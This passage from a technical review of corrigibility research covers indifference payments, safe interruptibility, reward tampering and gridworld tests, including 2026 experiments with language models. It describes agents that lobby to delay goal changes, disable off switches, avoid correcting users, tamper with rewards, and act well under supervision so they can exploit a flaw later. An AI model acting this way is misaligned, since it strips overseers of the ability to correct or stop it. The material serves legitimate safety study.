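Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, used a similar default to prevent the lottery trick. In the example, people will choose whether an AI should maximise *u* or *v*, and either choice is equally likely if the AI does nothing. The AI has a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. If it wins, it can spend the prize on raising the chosen score to 1. Otherwise *u* stays at 0 and *v* at 0.5. Under some kinds of indifference payment, the AI does best by forcing people to choose *u* exactly when it wins. Armstrong's fix scores each case by the goal people would have chosen if the AI had done nothing. Leaving people alone is then worth 0.325, more than the 0.3 from forcing the choice. The drawback resembles the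 one with the drunk adult. The AI has an incentive to learn what people would have chosen, but no particular incentive to preserve their ability to choose.

Later designs use the same counterfactual for rewards that an agent learns. One of these designs, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is the "counterfactual reward modelling" that Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described in 2019. Penalties for side effects also compare what happened with what would have happened under a default, often inaction.

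### Corrective rewards

Sometimes the operators want an agent to pursue one reward, R, until time *t* and another, R′, afterwards, without preparing for the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive a corrective reward for this, a single payment just after *t*. From then on the agent will earn whatever its own policy, $\pi_A$, brings under R′, so the payment first has to cancel that amount. It then has to replace it with what the agent could have earned by continuing with R:

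$$C = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', \pi_A, h_{t+1})$$

Before the change, the agent expects R′ plus this payment. Its expected reward from R′ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$E[\,V^*(R, h_{t+1})\,]$$

This is the value of following its current policy until the change and the best policy for R afterwards, so the agent behaves until *t* as if it would pursue R forever. Once the agent has received the compensating reward, it can no longer affect that reward, so it pursues R′. If the wristband robot changes from the door reward to the bar reward in this way, the compensating reward cancels whatever reward it expects from drinks. At the door it then compares an expected loss of 1/300 from honesty with 1/200 from giving everyone a wristband, so it stays honest.

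The two terms assume different continuation policies. The first assumes that the agent would have pursued R perfectly, and the second that it will follow its actual policy for pursuing R′. The difference is harmless in Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem, where the change comes at a fixed time whatever the agent does, but it matters if the agent can influence whether the change happens.

Suppose the best policy would earn 10 from R, but the agent would actually earn 7 because it explores, makes mistakes or is interrupted. Under R′ it would earn 4. If R changes to R′, the agent receives compensation of 10 − 4 = 6, for a total of 4 + 6 = 10. Without the change it gets 7, so it gains 3 by bringing the change about. The reviewer who procrastinates would likewise try to get reassigned every time if his editor then paid him for the review he could have written.

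Using the agent's own policy in both terms removes this incentive. The payment is then 7 − 4 = 3, and the agent gets 7 either way. But the designer would have to estimate how well the agent would have done, including its mistakes, and any error in that estimate would give the agent a reason to seek the change or avoid it. The incentive also disappears if the agent wrongly believes that it will always act optimally, because it then values its future under R at 10 and expects to gain nothing from the original payment.

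Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gave a general formula for agents that change from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁. The payment is the difference between the agent's own two estimates:

$$V(R_0 \mid \pi_0) - V(R_1 \mid \pi_1)$$

An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions but doesn't change its reward, so R₀ and R₁ are the same. An off-policy learner's estimates don't depend on which policy chooses its actions, so the two values are equal and the payment is zero. Armstrong concluded that such agents need no correction to be safely interruptible.

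Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the same reasoning to the two learning methods from the cliff example. Q-learning needs no correction. Sarsa does, because a forced action changes what it learns. The correction is

$$\alpha\gamma\,[\,Q(S', A_{\text{chosen}}) - Q(S', A_{\text{forced}})\,]$$

With this correction added, Sarsa learns as if nobody had interrupted it. If the chosen action is worth 5, the forced one is worth 2, the step size is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 0.27. The argument does not extend to a change of goal, because R₀ and R₁ then differ and the compensation is generally not zero, even for an off-policy learner.

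### Agents that learn their goal while pursuing it

A button changes the goal once, but an agent can also learn its goal gradually, for instance by asking people what they want. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that thinks the right thing to do is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because their expected value to it is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

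If the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1, so it doesn't ask. This is a simple error, since the agent's values will change after it hears the answer. If it judges each outcome by the values it will then have, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1. Its values won't change until someone gives the answer, so it avoids the question and causes three deaths.

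Armstrong's first remedy was to require that no action change the expected probability that a given goal is correct, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues later called unriggable. An agent that meets this requirement can still have a reason to avoid information. If it learns that the right action is whichever one it can do less of, each goal still has a probability of 1/2, but its expected score falls from 1.5 to 1, so it would avoid finding this out. Armstrong's stricter rule applies the same requirement conditional on any fact about the world.

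The 2020 paper, "Pitfalls", proves two general results about such agents. The first is that an agent with a riggable learning process can be close to making choices that are bad by every standard it might adopt. In the example of the child choosing a career, suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1. Asking the mother gives the child 9 by the banker's standard and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father gives it 10 and 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child asks the mother because it will then adopt the banker's standard and score 9. If it asked the father, it would adopt the doctor's standard and score only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its possible rewards leads the agent to make this kind of sacrifice, so an agent with an unriggable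 process never makes one.

The second result is that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. This equivalence does not make unriggable processes safe, because the agent that swaps its chess rewards would behave the same way if its process were described as the equivalent uninfluenceable one.

Their remedy is again a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time has an incentive to write the reward itself. Telling it to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on removes this incentive. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would have written.

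Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learning on a small grid. The agent starts one step from money, worth 10 to a banker, and one step from a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. It can walk to either parent to ask which career is right, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. A standard agent gives both careers equal weight until it hears an answer, then adopts that answer. A counterfactual agent adopts the answer it would have heard under the default policy of going straight to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct.

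| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
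| Parents agree; either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent walks over and hears it. In the second row, the agent also knows the answer and avoids hearing it. In the third row, the process is unriggable, and the agent still goes to the father, who is the wrong parent, because he is closer.

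The counterfactual agent does better partly because the test defines success by its default. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent would have been right in the third row. In a real system, someone has to choose the default and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Operators often want to make such changes because they discover mistakes in a goal only when they see what an agent does with it.

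### Holtman's repeated changes

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman kept the compensating reward that makes an agent indifferent but changed how the agent calculates it. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public presses a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to delay the button press. Without the compensating reward it lobbies, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the public never presses the button.

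When the button is pressed, Holtman's design adds to the agent's utility the value of continuing with the old goal minus the value of continuing with the new one, both calculated from the situation at that moment. The 2015 version instead calculated the old goal's value from cases where nobody presses the button. If the agent has just lost a lottery, Holtman's value for the old goal is the value of continuing after the loss, so the agent gains nothing by arranging for the button to be pressed if its ticket loses.

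In one simulation, the agent can bet a step's production at double or nothing, and an arm presses the button if the agent loses. An agent with a compensating reward modelled on the 2015 version took the bet at every chance of winning that Holtman tried, from 30% to 70%. With Holtman's compensating reward, the agent refused the bet below 50%, had no preference at 50% and accepted above it, as an agent indifferent to the button should.

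Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the method to any number of changes. People can upload a new reward function at any time. If *i* is the current function and *p* is the one from the step before, then in state *s* the agent receives

$$i + V^*_p(s) - V^*_i(s)$$

The last two terms cancel unless the function has just changed. To see why one formula covers repeated changes, suppose that from any state the agent's total is worth $V^*_p$, the value of pursuing the previous function forever. At the next step *i* will be the previous function, so the rest of the future is worth $V^*_i(s')$. The total now is

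$$\max_a E[\,i + \gamma V^*_i(s')\,] + V^*_p(s) - V^*_i(s) = V^*_p(s)$$

because the first term is equal to $V^*_i(s)$. The assumption is therefore consistent from each step to the next. Every change leaves the agent with the value it would have had without that change, however many follow.

Holtman proves that this agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function never changed. He also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads, provided that the uploaded function affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

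Holtman's payment also gives the agent a reason to protect its future goals, which Armstrong's original payment did not. Holtman's subtracted term assumes that the agent will pursue the new goal properly. If the agent secretly rewrote that goal in advance, it would later earn less reward as measured by the original version, and the payment would not cover the loss. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, the subtracted term depends on the agent's own policy, so the payment would rise to cover the loss.

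Holtman's payment does cover damage to equipment, because even an agent that pursued the new goal properly would earn less with a broken electric assembly line. In his simulations, the agent therefore refuses to pay for maintenance that only the electric line needs, and the line breaks down after the change, leaving the factory idle. One step before the change, the agent also stops production to build extra petrol-car machinery, which it never uses. It has a perfect model of the world, including the date of the change, but it plans as if the change will not happen. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps granting subsidies under the existing rules until the day new rules take effect. He adds a penalty for letting the equipment needed for later goals decay, so the designers have to anticipate what those goals will need.

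The subtracted term also creates a loophole that lets the agent raise its compensating reward by making the new goal look less valuable in the calculation than it really is. Holtman found that the agent might build a device that sabotages production only when it detects an agent with the new goal and no compensating reward. Such an agent exists only in the calculation, so the device would increase the reward without ever going off. A revised reward in the earlier paper closes this loophole by calculating both values for an agent with the same internal code as the real one.

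A harder problem is predicting what people would do in the hypothetical future used to calculate the agent's compensatory reward. Armstrong pointed out in 2017 that indifference methods often compare a world where people change the agent's goal with one where they try and fail. After failing, they would probably panic, try again or attempt to shut the agent down.

Holtman simulated a case like this. If the factory keeps making petrol cars after the public has changed its goal, people conclude that it is faulty and wreck the petrol line. The attack never happens, because the real agent would obey the change. But the compensating reward is based on a future in which the agent ignores the change, and the attack makes that future less valuable. The reward is then too small, so the agent may do better by delaying the change. In the simulation, it lobbied when each lobbying action could delay the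 change by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step, but not when the delay was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. Holtman found it encouraging that the most powerful agents did not lobby. But the same pattern means that an agent could pass a test while it is weak and start lobbying as it becomes more capable.

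## 2016 to 2021: agents that may be interrupted or given new goals

Armstrong's and Holtman's methods adjust an agent's reward so that it gains nothing by resisting a new goal. Some learning agents accept interruptions without this adjustment, because their learning rule already assumes that nobody will interfere with their later actions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) showed which common learning methods have this property. Later work showed what the property depends on and what drawbacks it has.

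### A robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Its designers want it to go outside, but half the time it rains and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore averages 0.5 per job, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

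Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of as an event in the world. An interruption has three parts. A function $I(h)$ gives the probability that the agent should stop following its own policy after history *h*. An interruption policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, says what it does instead, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. A number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 limits how reliably the agent obeys at time *t*. If its own policy is π, it really acts according to

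$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta_t I(h))\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

The numbers *I* and θ describe how the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, not how likely a person is to press it, so they belong to the agent. An interruption therefore changes the agent's factor in the formula for the probability of a history, but not the world's. A learning method can ignore interruptions if its estimates of the future leave out what the agent is forced to do.

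An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, whenever people interrupt it and whatever they make it do. To check this, take the history $h_t$ that the interrupted agent has actually produced. From there, compare the best policy, π\*, with the agent's own policy, π, supposing that nobody interrupts either of them again:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V(\pi^*, h_t) - V(\pi, h_t) \big] = 0$$

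The difference must shrink to zero for some sequence of $\theta_t$ that rises to 1. A weaker version of the definition only requires the average difference to shrink to zero. In both versions, the agent learns from a history with many interruptions but plans as if it will not be interrupted again.

### Why accurate forecasts lead to avoidance

An agent that takes interruptions into account perfectly can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a world of two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. In the second state, it can get a reward of 1 at every step, but people interrupt it there at least half of the time and force it to take an action that gives no reward.

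- If nobody ever interrupts, moving on is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2.
- If the agent moves on and accepts the interruptions, it gets 1 now, at most 0.5 on average at the next step, and at most 1 at each step after that. This is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75.
- If it stays in the first state forever, it gets 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

So an agent that forecasts its interruptions correctly stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Its policy remains 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted policy however long it learns. A safely interruptible agent keeps moving on because it expects 2, but it gets at most 1.75. Like Strotz's spendthrift, it never corrects this overestimate, but its operators can still stop it.

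Q-learning and Sarsa respond differently to interruptions here. Suppose the agent's estimates are already correct for the case without interruptions. In the second state, the usual action is worth 2, and the action that people will force is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. People then start to interrupt half of the time. Q-learning values moving on by the best next action, so its estimate stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimate drifts towards 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Staying for one more step is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the Sarsa agent stops moving on.

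Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that Sarsa is not. Their corrected version, Safe Sarsa, draws the next action in each update from the agent's own policy, even if someone has just forced the agent to take a different action. The corrective reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke later added to Sarsa has the same effect.

### How much exploration the proofs need

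These proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and interruptions can prevent this. If people always stop a robot at the same doorway, it never finds out what is on the other side. $\theta_t$ therefore has to stay below 1, so that the agent occasionally ignores the button. The agent also has to explore less and less, or it would never settle on the best policy.

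Both changes can happen as long as neither happens too fast. For example, on its *n*-th visit to a state, the agent can explore with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ and obey an interruption with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$. Even if someone presses the button every time, the chance that it explores anyway is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying every action. If both probabilities were 1/*n*, their product would be 1/*n*², which has a finite sum, and the agent might try some actions only a few times. With both probabilities at 1/√*n*, after 10,000 visits the agent explores 1% of the time and disregards 1% of interruptions. That is a serious drawback in an emergency button. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability of obeying can rise faster.

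They also proved a result about an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic world a program could simulate. With a small change to how often it explores, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense. They present this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, and it does show that great ability alone does not produce resistance. But this agent, too, plans as if nobody will interrupt it again, and an equally able agent that predicted interruptions correctly could have good reason to avoid them.

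Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and often without estimating the value of each action, could be made safely interruptible. Scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put down whatever it is carrying shortly before then, but an agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to.

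### When one car learns from another's interruptions

Several agents learning together can lose safe interruptibility even if each would have it alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for going fast and loses some for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because the penalty for being too close is smaller than the reward it lost when Adam braked. Adam still has full control of his car, but if there is snow on the road, he may be too afraid of a collision to use it.

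Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from the effect of interruptions on another car, so a rule that makes an agent ignore only its own interruptions would not help. While the other cars are also learning, no car has a fixed best policy, so Orseau and Armstrong's definition no longer works. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with two requirements: interruptions must not prevent the agents from exploring, and, given the current estimates, the state and all the agents' actions, an update must not depend on the interruptions.

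Q-learning meets the second requirement if every agent can see what all the others did. If agents see only their own actions, they learn the others' interrupted behaviour, which can happen even in games with a single state. The proposed remedy is to discard experiences affected by interruptions, but to do this the agents need a reliable signal that an interruption took place.

### An off switch and a flask of whisky

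Ignoring changes to its later actions is useful for an agent when people make the changes for a good reason, but harmful when the agent causes them itself. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test worlds, two of which show this conflict. In both, the agent walks across a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step.

In the off-switch world, the route leads through a corridor with a tile that, half of the time, freezes the agent for the rest of the 100-step episode. A button away from the direct route disables the tile. Without pressing the button, the agent can expect a total reward of at most (50 − 100) ÷ 2 = −25. Pressing it is therefore well worth the few extra steps, but the designers want the agent not to press it.

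In the whisky world, the agent's goal is to reach a gold coin, and drinking a flask of whisky on the way earns it 5 extra points of reward. After drinking it, the agent acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues attributed the behaviour of learning agents to the difference between off-policy and on-policy methods. Q-learning learns the best policy "if it could be followed", so its estimates assume the agent will walk straight to the gold even when drunk, whereas Sarsa learns how badly the drunk agent actually does. Rainbow, an elaborate relative of Q-learning, quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its updates used the rewards of the next three steps instead of one. Leike and colleagues called this partial on-policy behaviour and turned the feature off. The result could also mean that the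 behaviour depends on how much of the agent's real later conduct enters each update.

### Where the next action comes from

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the division into on-policy and off-policy methods does not predict how an agent responds. They defined a modified-action Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next. It also has a function

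$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s* if its policy is π. In an ordinary decision process, this is simply π(*a* | *s*). Here, the action executed can differ from the one that π selects. The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act. It also covers interruptions, worn-out motors, and errors introduced by compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

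Most learning methods estimate an action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of a successor action in the next state. When the chosen and executed actions can differ, the designer has to decide which successor action to use.

| Objective | Successor action in the estimate | Method | Modifications it takes into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | None; the method scores whole policies by the reward they bring | Evolution strategies | All |
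| Bellman optimality | The best one available | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | One drawn from the agent's chosen policy | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | The one the agent executes | Empirical Sarsa | Those affecting later actions, but not the present one |

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and move towards those that earn more. Q-learning solves the Bellman optimality equation, which does not contain $P_A$, the term for how actions are modified, so the solution is the best policy for the unmodified world. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result from interruptions to any modification of actions, provided that the agent still visits every state and tries every action infinitely often. Some modifications prevent this, and no general exploration rule guarantees it.

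Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to the earlier explanation. Researchers classify it as on-policy because it evaluates the policy the agent is currently choosing, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. The on-policy assumption is stricter than this label because it concerns what the agent actually does, which can differ from what it chooses. Virtual Sarsa does not make this assumption, and Empirical Sarsa makes it only for later steps.

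The empirical objective may also have no solution. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can gain 2 and stop, lose 2 and stop, or gain 1 and choose again. If its policy is to choose again every time, a supervisor forces it to take the loss instead. If the agent plans to take the 2 at the next step, choosing again now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it should always choose again. But if that is its policy, the supervisor forces the loss at the next step, so choosing again is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the agent should take the 2. Langlois and Everitt prove that randomising does not help, so the agent would switch away from any policy once it predicted that policy's results.

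### Tests of four algorithms

In Langlois and Everitt's own test world, the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting loses 3. If the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort.

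All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the behaviour shown below. The average rewards follow from the rules of the task. The last two columns show what each algorithm learned in slightly altered versions of the off-switch and whisky worlds. Langlois and Everitt's graphs for the altered versions show 15 runs per algorithm, but an appendix gives 10.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
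|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do far worse because they keep planning to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor keeps stopping them. Empirical Sarsa learns that entering reality leads to poor results, so it works in simulation, where nobody intervenes. It does not learn that its own behaviour in simulation causes those results. The evolution strategy finds the highest-scoring policy, which is to behave well in simulation so that the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in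 reality.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms are probably the most desirable, because they expose the flaw in the reward to the supervisor. This is a good reason to prefer them in training, when someone is watching and can fix the reward. The argument is weaker for a deployed agent, because the agent's blindness does not protect a supervisor who overlooks an attempt.

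The results in the last two columns are unsurprising given what each objective leaves out, but together they show a trade-off. Some algorithms left the off switch alone and some avoided the whisky, but none did both. An agent that does not foresee changes to its actions has no reason to prevent them, whether they come from a supervisor or from the whisky. The result for Virtual Sarsa is a little less firm than it looks in the table, because individual runs in the off-switch world alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

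A designer can escape the trade-off by treating the two changes differently. If each step's record shows the action the agent chose rather than the random one the whisky produced, Q-learning treats drunkenness as a property of the world and learns to avoid the flask. For the off switch, the designer can still record the executed actions. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the present state, so it fails with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. The designer also has to know in advance which changes the agent should foresee.

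These results come from small grids and simple methods, and not every learning method fits the four types. In another experiment, three options gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the environment was more likely to carry out options that the agent's policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa kept choosing the best option and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst one and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an early method that adjusts a policy directly towards actions that brought more reward, averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt state that it can behave differently from all the others and left a precise account to later work. Methods descended from it are now common in training language models, so the table is a poor guide to the results of such training.

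### The same worlds with language models

Two studies from 2026 gave text versions of these grids to language models. One of them, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash without telling them which actions were unsafe. In the off-switch world, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12. Claude took the longer route, giving up 4 points to make sure it reached the goal. In the whisky world, both models walked straight through the flask and usually failed to reach the gold.

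Some of the models could then reflect on their rewards and write themselves new instructions. Both now avoided the whisky, but Claude still pressed the button, the same combination that Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned. Claude left the button alone only after it also received a warning for each unsafe action. Gemini's results in the off-switch world varied too much to show a pattern. Gallego's experiment used three rounds of three episodes, repeated three times, so it illustrates the trade-off more than it measures it.

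High scores in these worlds can also mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models only the grid, their own position and the available moves. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 by the designers' measure, close to the maximum, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had negative scores. Qwen's score is weak evidence that it accepted interruption, because its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the tile stopped it, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

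All four models scored between 44 and 48 in the whisky world, which Çağatan and Zhao count as nearly solved. However, an agent that walks to the gold without drinking scores 44 in Gallego's version. If the two versions have the same layout, GPT-5-mini must have collected the whisky reward in many episodes to average 47.9, and the random moves that should have followed lowered its score only a little. A score near the maximum would then not show that the model had foreseen the effects of drinking.

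### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

Whisky changes how an agent acts but not its goal. An agent that can change its goal also needs an assumption about which goal to use when it judges the future. Everitt and colleagues described three kinds of agent in 2016. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present goal, while the hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the goal it will have at the time.

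| Agent | Goal it judges by | Policy it assumes | Rewriting itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

If satisfaction ranges from 0 to 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, no future can be worth more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by adopting a goal that scores every outcome as 1. No other action can be worth more, so the chess program with the bug would adopt such a goal at once. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that assumes its present policy will continue. They note that it also holds for an agent that predicts its later policy correctly, so accurate prediction does not protect an agent that judges by the wrong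 goal.

For a realistic agent, predicting its own future behavior accurately creates problems besides resistance to correction. If the agent is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning, because further learning would change its current goal. It may also have an incentive to stop exploring. Random moves usually lower its expected reward, so an agent that foresees them and can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove them, even if its designers included them to correct its mistaken beliefs.

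### Rocks and diamonds

People can also change an agent's goal while it works. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent would interfere with such changes. Write $S_t$ for the state at time *t* and $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force then. A standard agent at time *k* maximises the first of these sums, and a "current reward function" agent maximises the second:

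$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

A standard agent can gain by replacing its reward function with a more generous one. This gain disappears if the agent scores the whole future by its current reward function, $\Theta_k$, but the agent must still predict how it will act after a change. It can predict that it will follow the new reward function, like a sophisticated planner, or plan as if it will keep following the current one, like a naive planner. Everitt and colleagues say that the first agent considers its time-inconsistency and the second ignores it.

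An agent that considers its time-inconsistency has to predict every later reward function and work backwards from the last step, like the sophisticated filmgoer, while an agent that ignores it only has to find the best plan for its present reward function.

The running example is a grid with a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. At each step, the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

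The user wants diamonds, so the right values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent mistakenly starts with these reversed, but corrects them if it walks past the user, who stands on its direct route. Stepping on either of two special tiles flips the value for rocks or for diamonds between +1 and −1.

Suppose an agent can bring everything it wants into the goal area. The last two columns show what it then earns per step.

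| Agent | What it does | What it collects | By its own reward function | By the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 | Diamond and rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Considers its time-inconsistency | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores its time-inconsistency | Walks past the user and leaves the tiles alone | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that considers its time-inconsistency predicts that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds instead of rocks. That would be worse by its current goals, so it takes a detour to avoid the user. The agent that ignores its time-inconsistency expects to keep collecting rocks even after meeting the user, so it sees a detour as a waste of time. It sets out for the rocks, passes the user, and collects the diamond instead. It also has no reason to seek the correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go straight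 to the rocks.

### The assumptions behind the claims

Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams of which variables can affect which others, and look for a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the agent's reward. If no such path exists, the agent cannot gain by influencing the reward function. If one exists, it may or may not gain, so the diagrams can rule an incentive out but cannot prove that there is one. The arguments depend on three assumptions:

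- The reward function is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, which means that knowing it does not help anyone predict how the world will change.
- It depends only on the state of the world, and not on which reward function the agent has at the time.

Under all three assumptions, an agent that considers its time-inconsistency can have no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. An agent that ignores its time-inconsistency has no reason to influence its reward function, even without the second assumption. It plans as if its later selves will never look at the later reward functions, so it expects to learn nothing from them.

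Each assumption can fail in practice. If other people can inspect the reward function, it is not private, and an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If a user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the function is informative, and an agent that considers its time-inconsistency might tamper with the function to see how the user reacts.

### What the false prediction costs

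An agent that ignores its time-inconsistency accepts correction because it wrongly predicts its own later behaviour, and this leads to wasted work. Suppose it needs ten steps to push the rocks into the goal area, and the user will correct it on the eleventh. It pushes the rocks in, then has to push them out again after the correction to make room for the diamond. The user would have been better served if it had done nothing for those ten steps. The agent pushes the rocks in even if it knows exactly when the user will come, just as Holtman's car factory built machinery for petrol cars one step before the public changed the factory's goal.

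The false prediction also leaves the agent's goal unprotected against accidents. Suppose the user has corrected the agent, and the tile that flips the value of rocks lies on the shortest way to the diamond. The agent expects no benefit from walking around the tile, so it steps on it and from then on collects rocks as well. An agent that considers its time-inconsistency would make the detour, for the same reason it earlier avoided the user. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

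They link the choice to the learning method, suggesting that some variants of Sarsa may naturally consider time-inconsistency and that Q-learning may naturally ignore it. The experiments with modified actions make this plausible, but those experiments changed the agents' actions, not what the agents were rewarded for.

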